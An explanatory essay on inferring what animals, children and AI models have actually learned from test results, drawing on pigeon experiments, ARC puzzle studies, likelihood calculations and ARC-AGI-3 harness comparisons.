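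The canon also needs a definition of "higher". Sober proposes that one mechanism is higher than another if it allows everything the other does and more. The pigeon's three ways of matching fit this definition, since the general rule covers every display that the conditional rules cover, and the conditional rules cover every display a bird could memorise. An animal at a higher level should therefore succeed in more cases, and if it fails in those extra cases in a fair test, that is evidence against the higher level.

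But Sober's definition can't rank every pair of explanations. For example, when shown two different icons, a bird that judges how varied a display is tends to answer differently from a bird that follows the rule "same if all alike". Neither bird's abilities include the other's, so the canon doesn't favour either explanation.

"Mere association" is also ambiguous. Buckner distinguishes a process in an animal from the way a scientist writes down a model of it. The Rescorla–Wagner rule is usually presented as a model of links between events, but two researchers also wrote it as a program of symbolic rules, and it makes the same predictions either way. One later model based on value transfer keeps an updated strength for every item, which amounts to a ranking. It is hard to say whether this model is an alternative to transitive inference or a description of how an animal does it.

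The same ambiguity affects arguments about neural networks. Every network consists of weighted links, including the small transformer that learned a general procedure for modular addition, so saying that a network "only associates" doesn't establish its level of generalisation.

### When a failure reflects the procedure

Failure on the new items suggests that the learner doesn't have the general rule, because a learner with the rule would have got them right. This reasoning assumes that the procedure gave the learner a fair chance to use what it had learned.

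Psychologists separate performance, a learner's score on a test, from competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. A pigeon that is competent at matching may still perform badly with new pictures because it is frightened, and a language model's score can depend just as much on how the test is set up.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran the model again with two settings changed, so that it kept its reasoning between steps and summarised old material instead of cutting it off, and the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which Sol solved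 all six levels with the new settings, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Comparisons between learners need particular care because which learner does better can depend on the feature tested. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught invented categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a convolutional network. Size, shape or pattern defined each category, and in half of the conditions the training pairs made the relevant feature harder to pick out. Averaged over all conditions, the children scored 84% and the network 81%. But in the harder conditions, the network did better on size (100% to the children's 55%), while the children did better on shape (88% to the network's 58%).

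(The two scores are also not quite the same measure. The analysis of the children counted how many of the six category members they identified, so a child who said yes to everything would have scored 100%. The network's score also counted how well it rejected non-members.)

### What 16 out of 20 can tell us

Suppose a learner gets 16 of 20 new items right, where guessing would give 50%. We can compare three explanations by calculating how likely each one makes this result. If the chance of a right answer is *p* on every trial, the probability of exactly 16 is

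4,845 × *p*¹⁶ × (1 − *p*)⁴

where 4,845 is the number of ways to choose which 16 answers are right.

| What the learner does | Expected accuracy | Probability of 16 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the general rule, with some lapses | 90% | 0.09 |
| Goes by similarity to the training items | 70% | 0.13 |
| Guesses | 50% | 0.005 |

The result is about 19 times as likely for the rule learner as for a guesser, and 28 times as likely for the similarity learner, so we can set guessing aside. But it is only about 1.5 times as likely for the similarity learner as for the rule learner, which is far too small a difference to decide between them. A paper that reported only "significantly above chance" would leave out this comparison.

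With more trials of the same kind, we could find out whether the learner's accuracy is closer to 90% or 70%, but not whether it has the rule. The 70% expected from a learner that goes by similarity depends on the choice of test items, and such a learner might also score 90% if those items were more like the training items.

Looking at which items the learner got wrong is more useful. Suppose ten of the 20 items closely resemble training items and ten do not. The similarity learner might get 90% of the first ten right and guess on the others, which still averages 70%, while the rule learner should get 90% of each set right.

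| Right answers on similar items | Right answers on dissimilar items | Better supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 | Similarity, by about 18 to 1 |
| 8 out of 10 | 8 out of 10 | General rule, by about 4 to 1 |

Both results add up to 16 out of 20, but they support opposite conclusions. This is why Katz and colleagues checked whether their animals' accuracy depended on how similar the new pictures were to the old ones.

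A second test can distinguish rule learners from similarity learners even better if similarity leads to the wrong answer, as in the patterning test with foods and allergies. If the rule learner is right 90% of the time on such a test and the similarity learner 30%, a score of eight out of ten favours the rule by about 130 to 1.

Errors are more informative when the learner has to construct an answer than when it chooses between two options. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 260 people 75 puzzles that required working out a rule from a few examples and then colouring in a grid. Wrong answers to the same puzzle were often identical. Even a grid of nine squares with ten colours has a billion possible answers, so people guessing independently would almost never give the same one. Some may have made the same small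 slip, but widely shared errors suggest that people had inferred the same wrong rule.

### Right answers from unintended rules

These puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure how well people and machines reason about new problems. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver must apply the same change to another grid. When an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on one set of ARC puzzles in 2024, Chollet called it a breakthrough, but an overall score doesn't show which rules a model used.

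Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler tasks built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". The models received the grids either as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, or as images. In some conditions they could also run programs. They had to give both the finished grid and the rule in words. For comparison, the researchers used grids and rules that people had produced from images in an earlier study.

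The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. A rule was "correct-intended" if it captured the idea the puzzle's designers intended, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them. In one puzzle the answer was the colour in the middle of a strip. Claude's rule was to take the least frequent digits, sort them and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of which digits happened to stand for the colours.

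The table gives the results for models that could run programs. The last column, which combines right and wrong grids, is calculated from the published percentages.

| Solver and format | Right grids | Right grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Tasks with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 27% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 28% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 19% | 57% |
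| o3, images | 29.2% | 30% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 21% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 39% | 14.4% |
| People, images | 73% | 7% | Not known |

When the tasks were given as text, o3 did slightly better than people, but it stated an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its right answers, compared with about 7% for people. Its accuracy therefore makes it look better at finding the intended ideas than it was. It also scored 21 points higher than Claude, although the two stated the intended rule equally often.

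With images, accuracy instead understates how often o3 found the intended rule. It got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule on 40.0% of tasks. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place, and Beger and colleagues found signs of such visual errors in about half of o3's answers. o3's grid accuracy was 46 points lower with images than with text, but the share of tasks on which it stated the intended rule was only 17 points lower.

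o3's unintended rules worked less well than the intended ones. This counts against the objection that an unintended rule is no worse, since the designers' intentions are not part of the puzzle. In the text condition, about 96% of o3's grids were right when it stated the intended rule, and about 55% when it stated an unintended rule that fitted all the examples. Some of this difference may arise because o3 used unintended rules on harder puzzles.

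The comparison with people has several weaknesses. Nobody collected rules for people's wrong answers, and the researchers could not classify nearly 19% of the rules for their right ones. If every unclassified rule had been unintended or incorrect, the figure for people would be 26% rather than 7%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the unclassified rules leave the size of the difference unknown. People also saw pictures, and might have used tricks with digits if they had seen those instead.

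Sorting the rules required judgement. In a check with four judges, pairs of them agreed on 85% of rules. When the researchers ran 48 text puzzles three times, the overall results hardly changed, but only about 55% of a model's rules fell into the same class every time, so we can't tell from a single run how a model solves a particular puzzle. Strict marking also lowered Claude's score. Accepting grids in other formats raised its text score without programs from 60.2% to 72.5%.

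All three models are now old. In a preliminary test of the newer GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "&" and "#". Accuracy on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another, but the model still solved most of the puzzles it had solved with digits. It may have been using the order of the digits, or the symbols may have been harder for it to track.

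### ARC scores in 2026

Recent models have almost reached the maximum score on the original ARC puzzles. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on them in July 2026 and 90.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people could solve all 135 games without instructions, while every leading model scored below 1%. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's newest model.

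The scores differ because they came from different harnesses, the software through which a model plays the games. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, obtained 62.7% with its Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. It is therefore misleading to compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

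Neither figure is the percentage of games the model solved. At its launch, the benchmark scored each level by the formula

(human actions / model actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A model that completed every level but needed 26% more actions than the human baseline would therefore score about 63%. A low score may mean that a model never found the rules, or that it found them slowly.

It is debatable which set-up gives the fairer score. Chollet accepts general settings that are open to all customers but rejects software written for the benchmark. One reason is that a high score can depend on what the software's programmers knew about a game, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6. With software that people had written by hand for one game, the model scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

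Familiarity with the format can also raise a score. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, though there is no evidence that it used the test games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with Opus 5 having learned a rule that covers a type of game, but a few private games are weak evidence for this and no evidence about Astra.

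Astra's results rule out guessing and are strong evidence against the view that such models can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But the scores don't show whether those rules would still work if the games changed in ways the benchmark never varies. Astra's 99.9% score also leaves almost no errors to analyse, so researchers need a different test to find out.

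### Transfer, stated rules and internal mechanisms

Researchers have three main kinds of evidence about what a learner has learned.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to new items | A particular narrower solution is not enough | An untested cue may give the same answers |
| Rules the learner states | The learner can describe a rule that fits | It may have found the answer in another way |
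| Internal mechanisms | The network uses certain information to answer | The explanation may cover only some parts or some inputs |

Transfer is the most direct evidence, because a level is a range of new cases. It is also the only one of the three kinds of evidence that researchers can collect from almost any learner. But no experimenter can test every case in the range, so we need some reason to expect the same result in the untested cases.

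A stated rule can provide such a reason, because it implies answers for cases nobody has tried. Beger and colleagues found that the models' rules described their grids, right or wrong, in over 90% of cases, but a model may not have used its stated rule to produce its grid. Claude's rule about the second smallest digit and the simple rule "take the middle colour" give the same answer to that puzzle, so the answer can't show which one Claude followed. A language model that adds numbers with many narrow heuristics could still recite the method taught in schools, because its training text describes that method.

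Evidence about mechanisms doesn't depend on the learner's own account. Researchers swapped networks' internal activity between inputs and found a single pattern for "same" in some vision transformers, but not in others that also did well at relational matching. They could not have found this difference from test scores alone. But the method requires access to that activity, which outside researchers don't have for models such as o3 or Astra. Researchers must also check that the mechanism works the same way on new kinds of input.

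Buckner makes a similar point about animals. A behavioural test isn't enough on its own, because animals may pass it using very different processes, and a model of the process is of little use unless it predicts what the animal will do. He suggests that knowledge of brain anatomy could help connect the test and the model.

Researchers can use a stated rule to design a better transfer test, even without access to a network's internal activity. Suppose the strip in Claude's puzzle contains the digits 1, 4 and 7. The intended rule picks the middle digit and Claude's stated rule picks the second smallest, so both give 4. If the next strip is 4, 1, 7, the intended rule gives 1, but Claude's stated rule still gives 4. An answer of 4 would support Claude's account of its method, while an answer of 1 would suggest that Claude had used the middle position and described its method wrongly.
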